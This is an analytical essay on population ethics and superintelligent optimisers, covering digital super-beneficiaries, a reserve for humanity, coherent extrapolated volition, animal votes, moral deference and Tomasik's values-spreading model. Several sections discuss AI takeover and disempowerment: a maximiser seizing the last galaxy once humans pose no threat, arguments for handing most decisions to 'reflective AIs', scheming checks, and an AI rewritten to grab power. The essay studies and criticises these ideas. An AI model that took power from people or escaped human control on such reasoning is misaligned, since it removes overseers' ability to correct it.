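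| What the optimiser builds | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds that feel bliss and want nothing | Excellent | Worthless | Poor, even if pleasure is on the list |
| Minds that want fourteen stars and feel nothing | Worthless | Excellent | Worthless |
| Minds that make discoveries without wanting or enjoying them | Worthless | Worthless | Excellent, unless the goods must be wanted or enjoyed |

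An optimiser with the wrong theory could therefore fill the universe with things that have no welfare and, by its own measure, succeed completely.

One could instead build minds that do well on every theory. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that a compromise between moral theories might produce enormous numbers of such minds. Suppose each of the three theories has a probability of one third and their scores can be compared. An all-round mind is then a better choice than a specialised one as long as it takes less than three times the resources to build. But an optimiser certain of hedonism would build only the pleasure minds, even if the all-round ones took just 1% more resources.

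The best size for the digital minds is also an open question. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, the best option is a vast number of minds as simple as an insect's. If welfare grows faster, a few gigantic minds would be best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if the most efficient size turned out to be that of human minds.

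### Whether possible minds have a claim

People who argue for replacement count a good new life as a gain that can make up for the loss of an existing one. People who hold person-affecting views deny this, so on their view the ten possible minds have no complaint if the person keeps her resources, and we have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom reply that, on a strict view of this kind, we also have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

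Such a view protects people alive now much better than it protects humanity. Our descendants don't exist yet either, so the view gives no more reason to create them than to create digital minds. The strong version that Hong discusses cannot rank a future of people against a future of digital minds. An optimiser that followed it could keep everyone now living comfortable until they died, and then fill the planet with whatever it chose.

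The protection also weakens once digital minds exist, because their welfare then counts. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a government that pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds qualify and copy themselves quickly, each share soon falls below what a human needs to survive. Equal votes would also give those minds control of the budget. A simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful.

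Adding the Asymmetry gives strong reasons not to create miserable digital minds. But some versions also include a duty to keep the future's total welfare above zero. If some future misery is unavoidable, an optimiser with that goal might have to create very many happy minds to offset it.

*Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin, 2023) argues that, all things considered, we have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries. Conklin calls her argument anti-natalist, but it rests on the danger that super-beneficiaries would pose to their own survival and ours. If a superintelligence could remove that danger, the argument would lose most of its force. Benatar's asymmetry could not replace it, because it implies harm only in lives that contain some pain, and a designer might create minds that feel none.

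Other opponents accept that a world of digital minds would be better, but say people have a right not to have what belongs to them taken to create it. That right is a good reason for a person to refuse, but, as with Metzinger's machine, it would constrain an optimiser only if somebody wrote it into the optimiser's goal.

### Giving weight to groups

Hong wants a defence of humanity that appeals only to welfare, so that people who care about nothing else also have a reason to keep humanity going. He proposes adding up each group's welfare separately, then giving further welfare less weight the more that group already has.

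Hong supports this with a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each. The mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each but wipe out the bears. Many people would save the bears, even though the mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve produces 500. Some would say that biodiversity is valuable in itself. Hong thinks concern for the welfare of bears as a group can explain the same judgement.

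Suppose people receive *x*% of all resources and digital minds receive the rest, which they turn into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently. If each group counts for the square root of its welfare, the value of the outcome is √*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)). This is highest when people get about 0.1% of resources. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, the best share for people falls to about 0.01%. With a natural logarithm in place of the square root, the best split is half and half however efficient digital minds are.

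The result depends heavily on the curve, as it did in Ng's model of how feelings evolved. The square root gives people very little protection, since giving them nothing scores 316.23, only 0.05% less than the best split's 316.39. With the logarithm, the score falls without limit as people's share approaches zero, so no amount of digital happiness could make up for our extinction.

Hong's view also needs someone to define the groups. If all minds belong to one group, it becomes the total view and people are again replaced. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes prioritarianism, with the same result. Hong answers that to see which groups matter, we have to consult our judgements about how to share resources. This is a respectable way to do philosophy, but an optimiser could not then use the theory to discover whether humanity should survive, because its makers would already have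 used their own answer to define the groups.

The view also has odd results in other cases. In a world with a handful of very happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, the population's total welfare may be so large that doubling it counts for less than adding one more royal with a merely acceptable life. Hong considers other ways of adding up welfare within a group, but these have their own problems. Hong concludes that we must accept some unintuitive results for the sake of human survival.

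### A reserve for humanity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the possibility that a machine that does what is morally best would convert the reachable universe into pleasure. He suggested that we could set aside a small part of it, such as the Milky Way, for human civilisation, which would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom later compared three policies. One gives all resources to people, another gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and people 0.01%. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving people everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that 0.01% of it would far exceed all the wealth people have now.

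A strict maximiser would still refuse to leave us a reserve if it could safely take everything, because 99.99% is less than 100%. It might agree if people could resist, so that trying to take everything carried some risk of ending up with nothing. If the reserve is 0.01%, the attempt is worth making only if that risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the reserve is one galaxy in a hundred billion, a risk of 1 in 50 billion is enough to deter it. A small reserve is therefore easy to bargain for. But the bargain lasts only as long as we remain some kind of threat, and a superintelligence could probably reach the point where we were none and it would want the last galaxy too.

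Moral doubt might give the optimiser a more lasting reason to provide for people. Shulman and Bostrom say this depends on how the doubt is handled. Under some methods, the system should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if it calculates that this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that doubt should lead us to set something aside for people. An optimiser that multiplies probabilities by amounts of welfare would not respond to doubt this way unless someone designed it to.

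The system's makers could also make the reserve part of its goal, by telling it to maximise welfare everywhere except in the Milky Way. It would then obey, but only because they had already decided that humanity should continue even if that meant less total welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest protecting such an arrangement by creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep it. Many people would object to engineering a child's desires so that she consents to her parents' privileges. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds are different, because a programmer has to give a new mind some desires and there may be no natural default to leave alone. Engineered minds might also lack the inner conflict we would fear in the child.

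### The argument over AI companies

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. Hong wrote most of his defence of humanity as a research fellow at the same centre.

Hendrycks is most concerned about cases where people must choose between human survival and the most welfare. Suppose voters decide to keep humans in charge, but an employee believes that a future run by digital minds would contain 1,000 times as much welfare. If a plan to defy the vote had a 1% chance of working and failure would kill everyone, it would still have ten times the expected value of obeying. This follows for someone who strictly maximises expected welfare and believes those numbers.

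Hendrycks's evidence that people in the industry would act this way is weaker. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also lists friendships, marriages and past ties that link staff, especially at Anthropic, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and social ties are weak evidence of what someone would do with a superintelligence. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

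The article accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom as writing that "total well-being would be much greater" in a world populated with super-beneficiaries. It reports their compromise, but compares the human share to a terrarium without mentioning how rich they expect people to be. It says they renamed the utility monster to make the idea more palatable, but they say they did so because the old name is pejorative and potentially offensive.

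The article also says that Bentham's Bulldog thinks reflective AIs are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. In the quoted sentence, he compares them with "the default scenario", but he compares them with humans elsewhere in the essay. He would hand over most important decisions only if there were strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and they had already done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. People could keep the resources near Earth. Still, he says plainly that the best future has humans "disempowered in some sense", so the article is right about his conclusion.

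Another quotation comes from *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. The article explicitly compares an AI that seizes power with a person who does so. Davidson presents it as a rough research note and treats AI takeover as a serious risk. The words "humans suck" appear in the version he posted on a forum, but not in the version that Forethought updated in May 2025.

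Effective altruists replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum thread. One commenter says that a utilitarian can want people to survive and stay in control, because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. The commenter also complains that the article rejects impartiality because people dislike its conclusions, when slave owners would have disliked them too. Another points out that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even people who want happy digital minds to inherit the universe first need a reliable way to give a machine the right goals. These are good reasons for caution today, but most of them would no longer apply if we learned that AIs could be reliably happy. A utilitarian would then need another reason to keep people around.

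The article recommends an alternative from *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, May 2026), which proposes weighting the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are to us, so that a parent may care more about her child than about a stranger. Bentham's Bulldog attacked the theory soon after the paper came out, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He notes that, on the paper's illustrative figures, you should care roughly 360 billion times as much about yourself as about a foreign stranger. Under the theory, identical copies also share one allotment of concern, so making a million copies of a man under torture would hardly make things worse. And since the theory favours people who resemble you, it could justify replacing everyone on Earth with people more like you, even if they were less happy.

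A superintelligence that adopted the theory for itself might also be more closely connected to other AIs than to us, which would give it a reason to favour them. To protect humanity, its makers would have to tell it to use people's connections instead of its own.

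## Asking a machine to work out our considered values

A system that maximised welfare, balanced groups or favoured close connections would be following a theory that its makers had picked. Several writers want to avoid that choice by having the machine work out what people would value after much better thinking than anyone has managed so far, or what is really right, and then act on it.

The pond's thousand hatchlings came to −4,800 a year when an hour of dying counted as −20. Suppose their species lives nowhere else and a virus has painlessly made every adult infertile. A superintelligence could cure the adults using almost no resources. If it does nothing, the species will die out without anyone killing a fish.

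### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the machine starts from the people alive today. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines it modelling each person's mind and predicting what that person would want under better conditions. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", because he would have asked for box B if he had known. CEV extends this to everything people care about, through four changes:

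1. They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
2. They think faster and better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would find a simple one after another week's thought.
3. They are more the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The machine finds that he really hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a calmer Fred would be horrified. It leaves the killing out of his volition.
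4. They have grown up further together. The machine models people influencing one another, instead of each person thinking alone in a padded cell.

A woman who walks past the pond every day might want the fish saved because the place seems peaceful. She might change her mind after learning how the hatchlings die, or after realising that she would never breed dogs whose puppies nearly all died that way. A long argument with an angler might then change her mind back.

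People's wishes also govern the procedure. If Fred would not want his envy to count, the machine leaves it out. If people would prefer a different way of extrapolating, or none, the program rewrites or replaces itself. Yudkowsky therefore presents CEV as a way to find out what kind of system people want, not as a permanent government.

The procedure can go wrong for one person in three ways. Her extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, so that she saves the fish in half of the machine's forecasts and not in the others. They may contradict each other, so that she would regret either choice. Or they may be so far from her present views that she could not understand them even after years of explanation.

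### When people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wants the machine to consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. For example, if a strong preference had ten times the weight of a weak one, the 10% would win by 100 to 60. He also wants the machine to keep people's options open if the future depends on decisions they have not yet made.

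He also wants a "no" to require less agreement than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

This seems to protect the fish, since our future selves might value them. But people who care about the hatchlings could also say "no" to a thousand more births every year. The rule does not settle which "no" should win, because that depends on whether we describe the cure as preventing an extinction or causing many painful deaths. The machine could store the fish's DNA and let the population die out, which would keep the option of bringing them back. Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules within two days of writing them. He came to think that they might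 make the system too hard to improve, and that people should perhaps choose such rules later.

If humanity turns out not to want anything coherent, Yudkowsky says, the attempt must fail visibly and safely. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but he would allow them only about three tries, because with many they could in effect choose the result. He also considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. The judge might stop a good future because it looked shocking, as an American from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 over interracial marriage.

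Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, warns against trying it with the first very capable AI. The first system should do something much more limited, and people could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

### Bostrom's alternatives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares CEV with an instruction to do whatever is morally right. The machine would use its greater intelligence to work out what that is. This removes choices that CEV leaves to the programmers, such as whose wishes to extrapolate, how far, and how much agreement to require. It would also protect us from our own extrapolated wishes if those turned out to be cruel. But it works only if "morally right" refers to something the machine can find. What is right may also be very bad for us, for example if it requires the machine to turn the reachable universe into pleasure.

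His other instruction gives people more say. The machine considers only morally permissible actions, and among those it does what humanity's CEV would prefer. It shuts itself down if moral realism is false, meaning that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks.

Suppose that people would want the fish saved after all that extrapolation. The instructions then give these results:

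| What is true about morality | Do what is right | Do what is permissible | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to save the fish | They die out | They die out | It saves them |
| Either choice is permissible | It may do either | It saves them | It saves them |
| It is wrong to let them die out | It saves them | It saves them | It saves them |
| There are no moral truths | It has nothing to follow | It shuts down, and they die out | It saves them |

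CEV differs most from the other two instructions when it is wrong to save the fish. In that case, someone who trusts morality over human wishes will prefer Bostrom's instructions, while someone who thinks that people should run their own planet will prefer CEV. In the last row, the machine harms nobody by switching itself off, but the shutdown still decides the question because the virus goes uncured and the fish are lost.

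The machine has to use a welfare theory and an axiology, though none of the instructions contains either. If it is told to do what is right, it has to discover whether the total view is correct, while under CEV it has to predict whether people would come to accept that view.

### Whether CEV assumes a theory of welfare

CEV includes no theory of what makes a life go well. If everyone would become a hedonist after enough thought, the machine would promote pleasure, and if everyone would come to believe in an objective list, it would promote what is on the list. Yudkowsky tells people who want a particular morality built in that the extrapolation already includes their moral thinking. He says CEV would arrive at any argument that would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind.

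Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes account of a theory only if people would come to accept it. Some hedonists think that a fish's pain is bad even if no human being, however well informed, would ever care about it. In that case, the pain would have no influence on what a machine following CEV does. An idealised desire theory uses a person's informed wishes to determine what is good for that person, whereas CEV uses people's informed wishes to decide what happens to everyone, including those who never had a wish about it. Yudkowsky says that CEV has "no moral authority", and one can accept it as a fair way to make decisions without believing that what people would want is always good, but those wishes would still determine what the machine does.

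A theory of welfare can also come in through the details. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests several ways to help them:

- Serve whichever topping they would pick from all three at once.
- Serve the one that would give them the most intense enjoyment, judging by their neurotransmitters.
- Let them choose, and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
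- Work out what they would ask for if someone explained their circular preferences to them.

A hedonist would do the second of these, while the first and last rely on the person's present or idealised desires. The choice hardly matters for pizza, but it mattered a great deal for the paralysed patient.

The idealised self may also be a poor judge of your actual life. A reader's comment under Arbital's page mentions an objection by the philosopher David Sobel, in which the idealised self recommends death because ordinary life looks hopeless next to a perfect one. This objection has some force, since a vastly more capable version of you might misjudge your life in the way that healthy people misjudge life with paralysis. The commenter suggests giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time, so that it would see you as misinformed and not as disabled.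 This might help, but the restriction could exclude the extra intelligence that was supposed to make the idealised self wise.

### Who is in the starting group

Yudkowsky wants the machine to extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, including infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He admits that infants are difficult, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that the child should grow into a human adult. A machine that extrapolated the infant's own wishes might produce a very strange "super-infant". He expects everybody else's wishes to ensure that the child develops as a human. He leaves out chimpanzees, but they could be added later if people's extrapolated wishes supported it.

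Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the group whose wishes the AI extrapolates. First, we might be wrong that they matter morally, and if we're right, our own extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway. Second, their extrapolated wishes might be horrible. Third, animals can't support or oppose the project, while people who feel cheated can. Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally allow the people who build the AI to leave out the rest of humanity. The case for including all humans but not other mammals therefore rests mainly on the third reason, which is about avoiding conflict and doesn't show that animals matter less.

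One reader points out that many other groups could claim a say. Someone might want equal votes for everybody who has ever lived, votes for the people who would have existed in later generations, or more votes for the already powerful. If the question is which lives should begin, leaving out future generations is a serious limitation, because they are the people most affected.

According to Arbital's page, a small minority strongly opposed to cruelty to animals would probably be enough to prevent it, because most people would gain little from it. But the page also considers a world in which 90% of people would still like to own artificial minds as slaves after any reasonable extrapolation of their wishes. In that case, the people who built the AI could reject the result by a single yes-or-no vote of their own extrapolated wishes. The AI would then try again, leaving out any wishes that took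 no account of others. If the builders' extrapolated wishes were against that result too, the AI would shut down.

Bargaining rules can also give a nasty minority too much power. Suppose the extrapolated people negotiate, and a lottery gives one of them control of everything if they can't agree. Suppose also that 1% of them want hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the negotiations fail, the other 99% face an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts it. He adds that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to build CEV.

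### Giving animals a say

*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes a sentientist CEV, which would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds, rather than only those of humans. Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Perhaps men would, on reflection, give women's interests equal weight, but nobody would think it fair to rely on that. He thinks animals' interests are at greater risk of being neglected, because people feel less close to animals and already treat billions of them terribly on farms. A superintelligence that followed only human wishes might also spread wildlife to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer.

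Future beings need a special rule, because a machine that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after its actions could create enormous numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. Moret avoids this by counting only the beings that exist at each moment. New beings get a say as soon as they come into existence, and existing beings know this when they decide whom to create.

Moret's rule works surprisingly badly for the question about the fish. The only fish alive are the infertile adults, the ten in a thousand that survived their first day. Next year's hatchlings would have the strongest reason to object, but they don't exist yet. If the machine cured the adults' infertility, the hatchlings' wishes would start to count only during the hour in which most of them were dying. Moret would expect the machine to act on their wish not to suffer, so it might find a way to spare them pain,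 but his rule gives them no say in whether their lives should begin.

We also don't know what a fish's extrapolated wishes would be. Moret accepts that we have no idea what a squirrel's would be, and replies that people can't work out their own either. But a person starts with views about death, children and fairness that more knowledge could improve, while a fish starts with little more than hunger and fear. To give a fish an opinion about the future of its species, the machine would have to add most of the mind that holds it, and different additions could lead to different opinions.

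Roger Dearnaley argued that very numerous small creatures would outvote humans. With about 10¹⁸ insects and eight billion people, there are roughly 125 million insects for each person. Humans would lose even if votes were weighted by brain size. A person has about 86 billion neurons and an ant about 250,000, so each person would count for 344,000 ants. If all insects had as many neurons as ants, they would still outvote us by more than 300 to one.

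Arbital describes a scenario in which the animals vote for a world where they rule as emperors over other, suffering animals. Moret thinks this is very unlikely, because the victims would be counted too and few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape terrible pain. In a reply to comments on his proposal, he stresses that the machine would follow what animals would want after reflection, not what they want now. These are good answers to the fear of cruel predators, but they do not fully answer Dearnaley's objection, because insects could outvote us without being cruel. Farming kills vast numbers of them, and if blocking an action takes less agreement than approving it, their objection to being killed could stop us growing food. Each insect could be given a much smaller vote, but someone would have to decide its size.

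Moret does not claim that anyone should try to build his version. People who prefer ordinary CEV might fight it, which could leave animals worse off. A system designed to take digital minds' interests into account might also create huge numbers of them and then, through some error, fail to detect that they were suffering. A less ambitious goal would make that accident less likely.

### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

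All these proposals work much better if people would agree after enough thought. Yudkowsky thinks they might, partly because many disagreements depend on factual mistakes that the machine would correct. He also thinks that when people's wishes are combined, those of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while those of people who cared about everybody, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

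This applies better to ethnic conflict than to population axiology. Every population axiology requires giving up something attractive, and people cannot work out what to give up just by being kind.

Moral realists have a reason to expect agreement anyway. If there is a true answer about the fish, careful people might reach it from different directions, much as scientists using different instruments arrive at the same mass for the electron. But they might also share a bias that reflection can't remove, or find the truth and not care about it. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, but they can still expect agreement where people's starting values are similar enough. Otherwise the result may depend on what a person believed to begin with, or even on which argument they heard first.

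In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that the very best futures are a narrow target, which people would reach by agreement only if nearly everyone came to hold the correct moral view and was motivated to act on it. They doubt this will happen, and put more hope in trade between people who still disagree, as long as nobody can profit from threats and power does not end up in a few hands.

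Bentham's Bulldog describes a compromise for the case where there are no moral truths. The AI would act as if a parliament were voting, with seats shared out according to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. His illustrative figures are 50% for the total view, 30% for a person-affecting view and 20% for a critical-level view. If an hour of dying counts as −20, all three parties would let the fish die out. If it counts as −5, and the critical level is 12 points for a whole life, they disagree:

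| Party | Seats | One brood as things are | One brood if the hatchlings died painlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50% | +10,050 | +15,000 |
| Person-affecting view with the Asymmetry | 30% | −4,950 | 0 |
| Critical-level view | 20% | −1,950 | +3,000 |

As things are, half the parliament would save the species and the other half would not. If the machine could make the early deaths painless, nobody would have a reason to object to saving the species. This parliament can look for an option that each party accepts by its own standard, whereas the paralysed patient's machine had to convert satisfaction into hourly feeling. A more powerful machine would find more of these options. But if the machine could not prevent the pain, the parliament would still need a rule for breaking ties.

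### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In the same essay, which Forethought published in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog would rather build AIs that are good at moral philosophy than extrapolate people's minds, as CEV does. The AIs could keep changing their minds and would eventually be allowed to make most of the important decisions. They would pursue whatever is objectively best, or a compromise between human values if nothing is. This is close to Bostrom's instruction to do what is right, but adds the compromise as a fallback.

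The AIs would first have to show that they aren't scheming, that they hold stable preferences which change only for good reasons, and that they sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Several companies' systems might also have to agree on a plan before any of them could act on it, so that no company could secretly build its own interests into the plan.

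He argues against keeping people in charge and using AIs as advisers. Most people don't care much about wild animals, and he expects they would ignore a superintelligence that told them to care. If it concluded that the fish should die out, people would probably cure the fish anyway. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion.

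In chess, though, both players agree on what counts as winning. We know that Carlsen is better because he wins, and a beginner who overruled him would soon start losing. If the AI lets the fish die out, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether it was right.

His estimates of what is at stake are also very uncertain. He guesses that a world run on a good compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers towards any moral goal would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. If so, we would lose over 99% of the possible value by not steering towards any moral goal. But these guesses depend on how much better the best outcome is, which moral theories disagree about.

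On Forethought's site, readers of the essay raised the problem of verification. One had asked an AI for a critique, which described the problem as fatal because we could check whether an AI had found the right answers only if we already knew them. Bentham's Bulldog replied to a similar doubt that his claim is conditional, so we should hand over only if we have good guarantees. In a follow-up essay for Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers. He thinks AIs that fall short would probably still get closer than people do.

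We could check some of this work. An AI that found the mistake in Ng's model would have shown useful philosophical skill, since anyone can follow the correction. An AI's recommendation to accept the Repugnant Conclusion would be harder to assess. The AI might have seen something we missed, or its training might have made it more willing to give up one intuition than another. Agreement between several companies' systems would be weak evidence if they had all learned from much the same text.

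The other main objection is that people would lose control of their future. Bentham's Bulldog answers that nearly all future minds may be digital, and that keeping people in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than it protected. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds ordinary political rights and let them become the majority. A conversation about the essay that Forethought published also covers electing AIs as representatives, with "President Claude" as the example. One reader objected that people might notice no difference between a republic in which 99% of the voters were digital and a dictatorship run by one AI. Another worried that someone able to rewrite the AIs' minds could make them wise and kind, wait until they had won power, and then take control of every institution at once.

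Bentham's Bulldog says AIs under the control of a company or a state would not be the virtuous ones he has in mind. That is true by definition, but we would still need a way to recognise an AI whose virtue someone can switch off. He also suggests a legal way for people to take power back, at least if the handover comes early. This would be valuable, but it would work only if an AI that had become far more capable than everyone else were willing to obey it.

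He also argues that we can't avoid a future with alien values. Either we lock in what we believe now, as ancient Egypt might have done, or values will drift over millions of years. If they will drift anyway, he would rather have careful reflection guide them than competition. But many people care how their descendants' values change, as well as what those values become. A woman may accept that her grandchildren will disagree with her about animals and still not want a machine to settle the question for them.

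In another essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, he says humanity should think hard before it spreads into space, and that this need not take centuries once AIs can do most of the thinking. That seems to weaken the case for an early handover, because if machines could do the philosophy quickly, people could read the arguments and try to answer them before anyone did something irreversible.

### Taking a machine's word for it

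Suppose the superintelligence only gives advice. It says the fish should be allowed to die out, and the woman who walks past the pond believes it because it is much cleverer than she is. Most of us would see nothing odd in her trusting it about the virus, but many people feel that something has gone wrong if she trusts it in the same way on moral questions.

The philosopher Alison Hills explains this feeling in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral questions, and accepts a reliable friend's word that it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Without it, she may do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks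 it is fine to take moral advice, as long as you weigh it up and judge for yourself.

The woman at the pond could not say whether the same verdict applied to a species of frog or to people. If everyone relied on the machine this way, no one could notice when it went wrong.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that when you might wrong somebody, you should reduce that risk, and that sometimes the best way is to defer to a person whose moral judgement is more reliable than yours. Refusing to defer for the sake of your own understanding would put your moral development ahead of the people you might harm. Enoch can agree with Hills that it would be better to understand, but a doctor who has to decide about a ventilator tonight may not have time to work the question out.

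I find no conflict between these views about a case where there is time.

The decision about the pond isn't urgent, so the woman can ask the machine for its reasons and take a year to think about them. Enoch's argument also requires evidence that the adviser is more reliable, and nobody has a record of right answers about the fish to check the machine's answers against.

Yudkowsky also worried about deference. He thought a working CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves and just ask what they would conclude if they were wiser. Withholding its reasoning would protect people's habit of working things out, but it would also leave them unable to check a system that was shaping their future.

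People already rate machines' moral advice highly in some settings. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. But in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that participants trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future. Neither result shows whether the advice was right, since people can rate a bad argument highly because it is well written, and can distrust a machine even when its argument is good.

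## Whether to spread one's values before such a system acts

The values a superintelligent optimiser acts on would depend on the people alive at the time if it works out their considered values, or on the people who write its goal if that goal is fixed. Anyone with firm views about which lives are worth living might therefore do best to win others over before the system acts. Trying to change the values of other people or AI systems is called moral advocacy, or values spreading. Writers disagree about whether it would work and whether it is fair to people with other views.

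### Tomasik's model

In "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk", a 2013 essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines Bob, who wants to fill the universe with utilitronium, matter designed for maximum welfare. Bob reasons that he should first make sure humanity survives to colonise space. Tomasik thinks Bob has overlooked that most people find the idea boring or horrifying, so humanity, if it survives, will probably build something else.

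The model gives a universe full of utilitronium a value of 1 and an empty universe a value of 0. Any other future starts at roughly 0 too, because Bob thinks utilitronium would be so much better. *P* is the chance that humans colonise space. *N* people compete to shape the future, *U* of them want utilitronium, and each is equally likely to get their way, so the chance of utilitronium is *U*/*N* if humanity survives. Bob can raise the chance of colonisation by a proportion *X*, or the number of supporters by a proportion *Y*:

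- Work on survival is worth *X* × *P* × *U*/*N*.
- Advocacy is worth *Y* × *P* × *U*/*N*.

If *X* is 0.1%, *Y* is 5%, *P* is 40% and *U*/*N* is 1%, work on survival is worth 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.000004. Advocacy is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is 50 times as much.

All four inputs are guesses. Tomasik puts *P* above 10% and perhaps above 40%, and *U*/*N* below 10%. He thinks an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1%, but could plausibly achieve a *Y* of 1%, 5% or 10%. *P* and *U*/*N* appear in both products and cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the ratio of *Y* to *X*, and he gives no data for either.

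He also defines *X* inconsistently, calling it a cut in extinction risk but multiplying it by the chance of colonisation. If the risk is 60% and Bob cuts it by 0.1%, the chance of survival rises by 0.0006, not 0.0004. Correcting this makes advocacy about 33 times as valuable instead of 50, so the error hardly matters.

Advocacy does well in the model mainly because utilitronium has so few supporters. If there are 5,000, then 250 converts are enough for a *Y* of 5%. If there were 50 million, 50,000 converts would give a *Y* of only 0.1%. So the argument works best for unpopular views, and gets weaker as a campaign succeeds.

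### What the other futures are worth

Tomasik then drops the assumption that other futures are worthless and gives them a value *E*. Survival now matters even if Bob's side loses, so work on survival is worth about *X* × *P* × (*U*/*N* + *E*). Dividing this by the value of advocacy gives (*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *E*/(*U*/*N*)). If *U*/*N* is 0.00001 and *E* is 0.0001, the ratio is 11*X*/*Y*. With the earlier figures for *X* and *Y*, this is 0.22, so advocacy is still about four and a half times as valuable as work on survival.

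But *E* is another guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose 5,000 of the 500 million people competing to shape the future are supporters, and the alternative to advocacy is raising the chance of survival by 0.1%. The table gives the number of lasting converts Bob would need for advocacy to do equally well, allowing for the other futures that each gain for utilitronium displaces.

| Value of an ordinary future, if utilitronium is 1 | Converts needed |
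|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 55 |
| 0.01 | about 5,060 |
| 0.1 | about 55,600 |

Choosing *E* requires judging what makes a life go well. A hedonist may think ordinary human lives have negligible value compared with engineered bliss. Someone who also values friendship and knowledge may think an ordinary future would be at least a tenth as good as the best one. She would then have to convert more than ten times as many people as now agree with her.

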